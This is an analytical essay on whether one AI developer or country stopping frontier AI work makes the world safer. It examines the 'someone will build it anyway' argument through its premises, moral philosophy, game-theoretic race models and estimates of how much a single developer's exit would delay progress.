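# The argument that AI will be built anyway, so stopping alone buys no safety

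## The argument and its premises

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the mental work people do. Many AI researchers think such systems could escape human control, with results as bad as extinction. Katja Grace reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Some people conclude that the companies, or the countries that host them, should slow down or stop. A common reply, the inevitability argument, is that someone will build advanced AI regardless, so restraint by one company or country does not make the world safer.

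The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers against a huge body of data until the model performs well. This takes so much compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, that few companies can afford to compete. A developer's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer. Leads are hard to keep, partly because of distillation, in which a follower can skip some of the leader's work by training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

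Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, makes the boldest version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not keep from reaching the bottom. They reason that each technology depends on earlier ones, so nobody chooses the order in which inventions become possible. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and often several people do so at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. They argue that AI fits this pattern, since enough compute to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained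 GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that nobody is free to abstain from a technology that offers large and quick advantages, so the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Some people who fear AI also think it will be built anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026, and Quartz quotes him describing the coming transition as "both turbulent and inevitable".

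For a developer that worries about safety, the strongest form of the argument is roughly this. Suppose the most careful frontier developer decides that its next model is too dangerous, and stops. Its customers, investors and staff move to a competitor. A few months later the competitor trains an equally capable model with a smaller safety team. The developer that stopped now has less money for safety research and less influence with governments. On these assumptions, stopping was worse than useless. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog reports the same worry, that delay by some actors would "just yield the field to other, less scrupulous AI developers".

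### Four premises

That story needs four premises, and each of them can fail while the others hold:

1. Others will build advanced AI anyway.
2. They will do so with little delay.
3. They will be no more careful than the actor that held back.
4. That actor's restraint will not move them.

The inventions that Barnett and colleagues list bear mostly on whether anyone will build advanced AI at all. Disagreement on that point may be philosophical as well as factual. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less as disagreements about the machines. Luke Drago responds directly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total determinism and thinks societies can favour some technologies over others. Jan Kulveit objects that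 the determinist picture leaves out agency. He concedes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but argues that it could become one, and that a civilisation that acted on purpose could choose which of the possible inventions to pursue.

Even if Drago and Kulveit are wrong and someone will eventually build advanced AI, the image of the stream doesn't show how soon. Barnett and colleagues grant that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This concession matters little for their purposes, since they expect full automation to bring cures and abundance and want it early. It matters more to a cautious developer, which hopes to gain time.

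Simultaneous inventions suggest that stopping causes only a short delay when several teams are already working on the same thing, but they are a poor guide to cases where nobody else is trying. Grace's example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Frontier AI looks more like the jet engine than like penicillin, because several rich companies are chasing the same capabilities, so a single company's withdrawal seems more likely to delay the field by months than by decades. That is still a delay, and Grace suspects that people who see that a delay cannot last for ever wrongly go on to treat it as no delay at all.

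The premise about care depends on who stops. If the most careful developer drops out, its replacement will be less careful, but a reckless developer's replacement may well be more careful, in which case stopping makes the world safer even if it causes no delay. Developers are not neutral judges of which case they are in. Joe Carlsmith wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. In it, he lists among the usual motives for racing that each side expects its own development to be safer than its competitor's, though they cannot all be right.

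Barnett and colleagues hardly argue for the premise that one company's restraint won't change what others do; they treat the rest of the world's behavior as fixed. A prominent company's decision to stop could give regulators confidence, or give a rival's worried employees an example to cite. It could also lead rivals to speed up if they see an opening.

Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, uses the same name, "the inevitability argument", for the broader claim that businesses, universities and armies must adopt AI or fall behind. He advises readers to look at who makes such claims, since AI companies make money from adoption. (The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.) This financial interest is a good reason to check the premises, but it does not show that any of them is false. Eisikovits also grants that the argument has "real purchase" in national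 security, but he objects that it draws attention away from limits that rivals could agree on.

### Unilateral, conditional and joint restraint

"Slowing down" can mean three things. Unilateral restraint means that one firm or state slows or stops without a promise that others will do the same. Conditional restraint means that an actor commits to slow or stop if named others do too. Joint restraint means that several actors slow down together by agreement, law or treaty.

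The four premises concern an actor that stops alone. A company that offers to stop if its three closest rivals also stop does not fall behind while they refuse. If they accept, the developers most likely to replace it have stopped too. Opponents can still reply that the rivals will never accept, that they will accept and cheat, or that someone outside the deal will continue, and Carlsmith treats all of these as serious obstacles. But these claims about bargaining and verification need their own evidence, because they do not follow from the claim that someone else would go ahead if one actor stopped alone.

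Many advocates of a pause ask only for the conditional or joint kind. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement with China and an opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. The supporter cites three advocates:

- PauseAI, an activist group, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.
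- Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that he does not want any one country to stop alone and fall behind. He wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt together.
- David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, gives a sequence. Company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China agree to a conditional pause, and then the pause becomes international.

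Krueger adds that the United States does not pause unilaterally at any step in his sequence. Three quotations are too few to show how common this position is, and Alexander wrote both sides of the dialogue. His remark that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause is an impression, and it concerns countries more than companies. Still, the three are prominent, and an objection to unilateral restraint does not apply to what they propose. A harder question for them is who would begin. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, warns that key groups may not engage with pacing (deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances) until the American or Chinese government treats it as at least a possibility.

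Unilateral restraint does have defenders, and Carlsmith distinguishes two forms of it. A developer can burn a lead, which means slowing down to work on safety for as long as it stays ahead. This gives it only as much time as the size of its lead allows. A developer can also drop out of the race, accepting that it will fall behind. Carlsmith says it might do this because the risks of continuing are too high, because leaving could take a little pressure off everyone else, or because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. After dropping out, it can still publish safety research for others to use.

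### What it costs to be wrong about the risk

Part of the argument's appeal is that it makes being wrong about the danger matter less, which is reassuring to anyone who finds the debate about AI risk hard to settle. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, but a developer believes it is close to zero and continues. If nobody else could build the technology, stopping would have removed the whole risk, so the mistake adds 20 percentage points. If others would build it anyway, most of that risk would exist even if the developer stopped, and the mistake adds only the amount that stopping would have removed. If stopping would have removed none, the developer could badly underestimate the danger and still make nobody less safe by continuing.

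Everything then turns on how much safety restraint buys. In percentage points of the chance of catastrophe:

safety bought = (months of delay × risk removed per month) + (chance others follow × risk removed if they do) − (chance a less careful developer takes the lead × added risk)

Delay here means how long restraint postpones a given level of AI capability anywhere in the world. It matters because researchers can use the extra months to make systems safer. Influence is the chance that others follow the restrained actor's example. Replacement is the degree to which others do what the restrained actor would have done, and the damage from it is subtracted.

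The following numbers are invented, to illustrate the sum. One developer's restraint delays AI by 2 months, and each month removes 0.2 points of risk. There is a 5 percent chance that others follow, which would remove 5 points, and a 30 percent chance that a less careful developer takes the lead, which would add 2 points. So:

2 × 0.2 + 5% × 5 − 30% × 2 = 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.6 = +0.05 points

The table changes the assumptions about delay, influence and replacement and leaves the other figures alone.

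| Illustrative case | Delay | Influence | Replacement | Safety bought | Same case, every risk ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months of delay | +0.40 | +0.25 | −0.60 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| No delay, no influence | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −6.0 |
| 6 months of delay | +1.20 | +0.25 | −0.60 | +0.85 | +8.5 |
| Leader burns a 2-month lead and nobody overtakes it | +0.40 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.65 | +6.5 |

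The case with no delay and no influence grants every premise of the inevitability argument, and in that case restraint does harm. With 6 months of delay, restraint does good. In the 2-month example, it does slightly more good than harm, but the result turns negative if the delay falls below 1.75 months, if the chance that others follow falls below 4 percent, or if the chance of a less careful leader rises above 32.5 percent.

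The last column matters most for the debate. Multiplying every risk figure by ten multiplies the answer by ten but doesn't change its sign. Someone who thinks AI is mildly dangerous and someone who thinks it is extremely dangerous should therefore agree on whether stopping alone makes the world safer, if they agree about delay, influence and replacement. Much of the argument about how likely catastrophe is could be irrelevant to this question.

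The level of danger still matters in some ways. The sum covers only safety, and restraint has other drawbacks, such as delaying AI's benefits. Carlsmith offers a rough way to compare them for an idealised slowdown that everyone joins. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would abolish both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The invented figure of 0.2 points a month comes to 2.4 points a year, well above that range. If the risks were ten times smaller, it would come to 0.24 points, enough to offset the other existential risks but not the ordinary deaths. The level of danger may also affect how much one party's restraint influences others, since they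 are more likely to follow if the danger is obvious.

Even a fraction of a percentage point of extinction risk is a large expected loss. With about 8 billion people alive, 0.05 points amounts to 4 million expected deaths, and 0.85 points to 68 million. Every developer can also reason this way. If five companies each count only the small risk that their own withdrawal would remove, all five may go ahead, and none will have counted the 20 points of risk they produce together. The calculation correctly describes one company's choice, but it gives no reason to think the five could not do better by agreement.

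The sum simplifies real cases. In an article for TIME, Grace lists what decides whether going slower is worthwhile, including two factors that the sum omits: how far one party's safety work reduces the risk for everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. If a developer that drops out keeps doing useful safety research, restraint reduces risk more than the sum shows. If coming second means living under a hostile power's AI, a developer or a state might race even where restraint would reduce risk somewhat. Payoff tables can account for these factors more fully.

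### Whether replacement excuses the act

Whether "someone else would do it" excuses doing it is a separate moral question. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support and poor job prospects, could take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take the job. A careful AI developer who stays in the race to keep a careless one from winning reasons in much the same way. Williams doubted that George should take the job. He thought that a person's commitments are part of who that person is, and that someone who drops them whenever doing so would have better consequences loses his integrity.

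Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". As the Pomona College course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) summarise his view, an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but people claim to make no difference far too readily. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do useful research instead. The refusal may also shift colleagues' opinions a little, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these side effects will not always justify refusing. His counterexample is an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other employment, whose situation is close to George's.

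Glover also rejects the idea that a person's share of a harm can be too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits return, now uneasy about harming anyone, and each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. This principle fits harms that build up by degrees, including the case of the five companies above, fairly well. It does not help in cases of pure replacement, where the total harm would have been the same without the act.

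Glover takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn the principle that evil may come into the world, but not through me. Carlsmith describes a version for AI, in which a developer will not risk destroying humanity even if someone else is going to do it anyway. Such a developer can consistently accept all four premises and still stop building AI. Glover admired people who refuse on this principle but thought them sometimes mistaken, because if a refusal makes the outcome worse, the harm falls mostly on other people.

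## What race models say about stopping alone

Whether rivals would follow a developer that stops depends partly on what they could gain by continuing, which game theory can model. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how much a developer values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including its own survival. In the three games below, each developer gets a payoff of 4 if both hold, and p is the probability that the rival holds.

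| Game | Race alone | Hold alone | Both race | Average payoff from holding | Average payoff from racing | When holding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4p | 2 + 3p | Never |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4p | 2 + p | When p is at least 2/3 |
| Building endangers the builder too | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 3p | p | Always |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing beats holding by 2 − p, which is positive whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, though both would prefer 4. People who say that nobody can risk stopping usually have this game in mind.

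The trust dilemma changes only the value of racing alone, which is now 3, less than the value of holding together, perhaps because a developer that races alone still risks its own survival. A developer that is 70 percent sure its rival will hold should hold too, and one that is 60 percent sure should race. In the third game, building is so dangerous to the builder that holding is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to race.

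Suppose one developer stops first, in public, and cannot easily restart. In the prisoner's dilemma, its rival then gets 5 for racing and 4 for holding, so it races. In the trust dilemma, the rival gets 3 for racing and 4 for holding, so it holds. Unilateral restraint works only in the trust dilemma, and the only difference is that winning alone is worse there than nobody winning. Even in that game, a developer that stops first gets 0 if it has misjudged its rival, a risk that conditional restraint avoids.

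These payoffs measure what is good for the developer, which may not be good for everyone else. A company could make the world safer by stopping and still be worse off itself.

### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace argues that AI may not resemble a classic arms race. Her first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gives up one unit to build weapons, and one who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the second, building destroys everything for everyone, so neither player has a reason to build, whatever the other does. The third game lies between these two. Building might cause a disaster in which each player loses ten units, but if they survive, a lone builder takes ten units from the other.

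With a 50 percent chance of disaster, a player who builds alone loses 1 unit on average, so each player does best to copy the other. On her payoffs, the game is a trust dilemma of this kind whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range, racing is better whatever the other player does, and above it, holding is better.

In her numbers, extinction and losing everything to a rival are equally bad, each a loss of ten. If extinction is ten times worse than that, the lower threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent, so a player who trusts its rival should hold even when the risk is fairly modest. The upper threshold stays the same, because disaster in this game is equally likely whether one player builds or both do. If the rival is going to build, joining in adds no danger, so the severity of extinction doesn't affect the choice.

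*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which both sides would suffer the catastrophe. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting, and the fear that the other side will build the AI first determines the choice. This is the inevitability argument in mathematical form, and I see no error in the logic.

 Its weak point is the assumption that the chance of catastrophe stays the same however many developers build and however carefully they work.

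Grace gives a case where that assumption fails. In her model, an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is slightly more likely to waste a good outcome. The player has a 50 percent chance of winning if it does no safety work and no chance if it does only safety work. But half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's system. The player should therefore put everything into safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the chance of winning. If the rival ignored the research, the case for giving up the race would be much weaker.

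In TIME, she adds that one side can win a classic arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he trusts his own footing more than Bob's, and Bob might sprint anyway.

### The prize for winning

The usual reply is that the winner may well keep control of its system and would then have a decisive advantage over everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a blunt version from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't".

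This reply makes two claims, which affect the payoffs differently. If winning is very valuable, racing alone may be worth more than 4, which turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. If losing is terrible, holding alone is worth less than 0, but the game remains a trust dilemma because a developer still has no reason to race if its rival is certain to hold. It just needs to be more confident that its rival will. If holding alone has a payoff of −4, for instance, a developer should hold if it is at least 86 percent sure its rival will hold too, up from 67 percent.

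Katzke and Futerman accept the decisive advantage for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that a race on these terms is extremely dangerous for the state that starts it:

- A rival that understands what is coming would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack it before completion.
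- The advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump too fast for others to catch up, and a jump that fast leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.
- The few people in charge of the system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both hold off and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold off if there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor verification could support an agreement.

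They also describe a case where a state would build superintelligence. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival would take the 10 percent risk. But if the chance that China builds drops below 10 percent, the same state should hold back, and a treaty would aim to lower the chance that far.

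Much of this depends on the assumption that states want survival above all. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might prefer a 90 percent chance of it to a safe stalemate, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a race could also drop the claim of a decisive advantage and say only that a lead would be useful. That avoids the trap, but it also makes falling behind less of a disaster, which weakens their case against stopping.

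### What happens when one team leaves

A choice between racing and holding leaves out how carefully each developer works. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let every team choose its own level of care. Their model works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
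3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The last quantity, e, is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

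Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning and would now win with a more dangerous system. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

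If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how careful it can be. It sets its safety level, s, equal to that lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
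|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win and so loses less by cutting safety. Information about rivals raises it because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. The risk falls when skill matters more. With µ = 2, the figures for three teams fall to 33 and 53 percent. However, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce risk, because the winner is more likely to be strong enough to win while taking precautions.

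This model assumes that some team always builds AI, and it does not include time, so one team's withdrawal cannot delay AI. It can still reduce the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 percent, because the remaining teams put less pressure on each other.

When capabilities are public, the effect of one team leaving depends on which team it is. With three teams, the average risk is 75 percent. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's lead doubles on average and the risk falls to 50 percent. If the weakest team leaves, the risk doesn't change. If the leader leaves, the average risk is still 75 percent, because the new leader's lead is on average as large as the old one's. But if the leader is 0.4 ahead of the second team, and the second is only 0.1 ahead of the third, the leader's exit raises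 the risk from 60 to 90 percent. In this model, a careful leader's fear of handing the race to someone worse is justified when it is far ahead and the other teams are close together.

A team can even gain by leaving the race. With three teams, no information, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.44 if all three race. If one leaves, the other two take full precautions, and the team that left gets 0.5. Leaving can't benefit a team at e = 1, where a rival's success is worth nothing to it.

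The teams differ only in capability, however, so none cares more about safety than another. If the team that left cared more than the rest, its exit would do more harm than these figures suggest.

### Leaders, laggards and delay

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to two states. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses moves more slowly but is completely safe. A pausing state can still win, so pausing here is closer to giving up a lead than to leaving the race. They express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Their formulas give the following thresholds for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. The leader in the table has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same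 choice.

| State | Cost at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | Cost at which pausing pays if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when they are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | Any | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When two states are level, they are in a trust dilemma if catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. When one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races on if that ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent, because the leader often still wins, with a safe system. When the states are level, one state's pause reduces it only to about 12 percent.

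The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its account of the laggard has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that restraint can have some influence, at least among people playing a game.

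*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models delay and risk in a race between three equal companies. When each puts half its compute into making AI more capable, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule that serves the three companies best, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If one company follows that rule alone, its rivals cut the share of compute they put into capabilities from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. One company's restraint therefore lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, compared with 69 if all three follow the rule.

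Most of those 18 points follow from how Gan divides up the danger. Each company accounts for a third of it, so one that almost stops removes almost a third. Even if its rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent. If most of the danger came from whichever company won the race, one company's exit would remove much less. The rivals' response also depends on the assumptions. When the prize for winning is small compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins, rivals speed up if one company shows a little restraint.

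Gan's results are worse for voluntary promises. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for most of that gap. If all three promised to follow the common rule, each would gain by breaking its promise. One company's restraint does considerable good in this model, but none of the three has a commercial reason to hold back.

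### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25 percent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. The countries choose only how fast to go, so the model cannot be evidence that someone will build such AI.

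Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, advise readers to put little weight on the numbers in such tables beyond their order. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but not to work out how much trust stopping requires. The first table above and Katzke and Futerman's both describe trust dilemmas, but the trust required is two in three in the first table and one in nine in theirs.

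In several of the models, greater danger discourages racing. Abraham and colleagues find cooperation more stable when countries think the costs of a race exceed the advantage of coming first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

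People who disagree about which game AI developers are playing may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. In Grace's third game, with extinction ten times as bad as defeat, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent should race whatever the rival does, while someone who puts it at 20 percent should hold back if the rival will too. If one developer stops, that will not lead the other to stop when both believe the 1 percent figure, but it might when both believe the 20 percent figure.

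## How much one developer's withdrawal would delay AI

A developer that stops may delay AI even if no rival follows. In the hypothetical calculation given earlier, a difference of a few weeks in the delay determined whether stopping alone made the world safer. No company has yet permanently stopped developing frontier AI while in the lead, so estimates of the delay rely on indirect evidence. They range from zero to ten years.

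### The gap to the runner-up

If the leading developer stops, the frontier falls back to the second-best developer's level, so the delay equals the leader's lead. The research group Epoch AI helps to measure such leads with its public Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took first place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

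Seven weeks is how long a model stays on top, and a company's lead can last longer, because OpenAI often overtakes itself. Only about eight of the 17 changes moved first place from one company to another, which is roughly one every three and a half months. It is more useful to ask how long another company took to match each leading OpenAI model. The scores that Epoch AI publishes give these recent cases:

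| OpenAI model | Release | First rival model to match it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (0.3 points short) | 7 weeks |

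By this method, OpenAI's exit at one of those moments would have delayed AI by roughly two to three and a half months. A second-place company's exit would have caused no delay. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both left in June 2026, the best remaining model would have been Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies had passed its score in early February, so the frontier would have fallen back about four months.

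These gaps are approximate because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and old scores shift when it adds new tests. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead in the later scores used above.

Followers may also be further behind than they look because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. The effect seems large for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that these models have trailed the best closed models by four months on the index since January 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are mostly private. Nobody has shown that the same bias affects the runner-up among closed developers, but if it does, the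 true leads are longer than the table suggests.

A bigger problem is that the index dates models by their public release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. The gap between two companies' releases matches the gap between their models only if both hold their models back for the same time. If one waits six months and the other two, they can release on the same day even though the first finished its model four months earlier.

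A developer's internal models can be ahead of its public ones. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, Anthropic's engineers were using a model called Mythos in spring 2026 that outsiders could get only for cybersecurity work. *Beware delaying public deployment* discusses one reason to widen this gap on purpose, which is to give defenders more time to prepare for misuse. A company that did this could have a long lead that public rankings would not show.

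### One developer's share of the effort

Another way to estimate the delay is to calculate how much of the total work would stop, regardless of who is ahead. Suppose three equal developers do all the frontier research and learn from each other's results, and the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of their combined effort because extra researchers and chips partly repeat what others are doing. If one developer leaves and its chips sit idle, effort falls to two-thirds of its previous level and speed falls to √(2/3), or about 82 percent. Progress that would have taken 12 months now takes 12 ÷ 0.816 = 14.7 months.

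With other assumptions the sum becomes:

new time = old time ÷ (1 − s × (1 − a))^k

Here s is the departing developer's share of the effort, a is the fraction of its chips and staff that rivals take over, and k is how strongly speed responds to effort. The example uses s = 1/3, a = 0 and k = 1/2. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Time for 12 months of progress | Delay |
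|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Rivals take over half its chips and staff | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| Rivals take over everything | 12.0 | 0 |
| Five equal developers, not three | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| The departing developer did half the work | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| Speed is fully proportional to effort (k = 1) | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| Speed responds weakly to effort (k = 1/4) | 13.3 | 1.3 |

Nobody knows k well, and changing it from a quarter to one multiplies the delay by more than four.

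The delay also depends on how far away dangerous AI is. The gap to the runner-up sets progress back once, but the lost effort slows it in every later month. With the original assumptions, three years of progress would take 44 months instead of 36. Growth in the industry shortens the delay. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that installed computing capacity for AI doubles about every seven months. If all effort grew that fast, the two remaining developers would match the original effort of all three in about four months, and the total delay could never exceed that, however distant the goal. The number of skilled researchers surely grows more slowly than the number of chips, so the real limit would be higher.

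How much rivals would absorb depends partly on how the developer leaves. Chips were scarce in 2026. The same essay reports that rents for four-year-old chips had begun to rise sharply, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was handing its huge Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic because it could not make use of it. Other companies would probably take over a bankrupt developer's chips just as fast. But a developer that stops for safety reasons could keep its chips and use them for safety research or to serve customers with its existing models. That would be expensive, and the developer could not stop its researchers from taking jobs elsewhere.

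Customers who left the developer would bring its rivals money for their next models, but the rivals would have to serve them with chips that they could otherwise have used for training. While chips are scarce, the first effect of a large competitor's exit might be a shortage of chips at the remaining companies.

The gap method and the share method give different estimates because they rest on opposite assumptions about how much developers learn from each other. If each worked in complete secrecy, only the leader's withdrawal would delay AI, and the delay would equal its lead over the runner-up. If they shared everything, each one's work would help the rest, so losing even the third-place developer would slow the field. Real developers fall between these extremes. They publish less than they used to, but staff change jobs, and competitors can see from a released product what is possible.

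### Who opens new paths

Both calculations treat one developer's work as interchangeable with another's. This may be wrong if a company makes investments that others would not make for years. The usual example is OpenAI, which spent unusually large sums on scaling (training ever larger models on more data) when many researchers doubted that this would achieve much. In September 2024 it released the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On this view, rivals had access to the same ideas but spent heavily on them only after OpenAI had shown that they worked.

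People on internet forums have tried to put numbers on the effect of particular companies. Their guesses are opinions, with little calculation behind them:

- If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later, according to a comment under Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.
- Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by 3 to 5 months by mid-2023, mainly because competition from it led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.
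- If OpenAI had not bet on scaling, the world would have waited another 3 to 7 years for something like ChatGPT.
- If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disappeared, the field would lose a year or two before others took their place.
- If the same three stopped, AI would arrive 5 to 10 years later.

These estimates differ partly because they address different questions. Cancelling one product launch is a much smaller change than removing three companies. The date of withdrawal matters too. OpenAI's early bets have already succeeded, and rivals would still know that if it left now. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* takes the view that Anthropic's founding probably shortened the time to advanced AI significantly, but that its continued presence now shortens it "at least a little".

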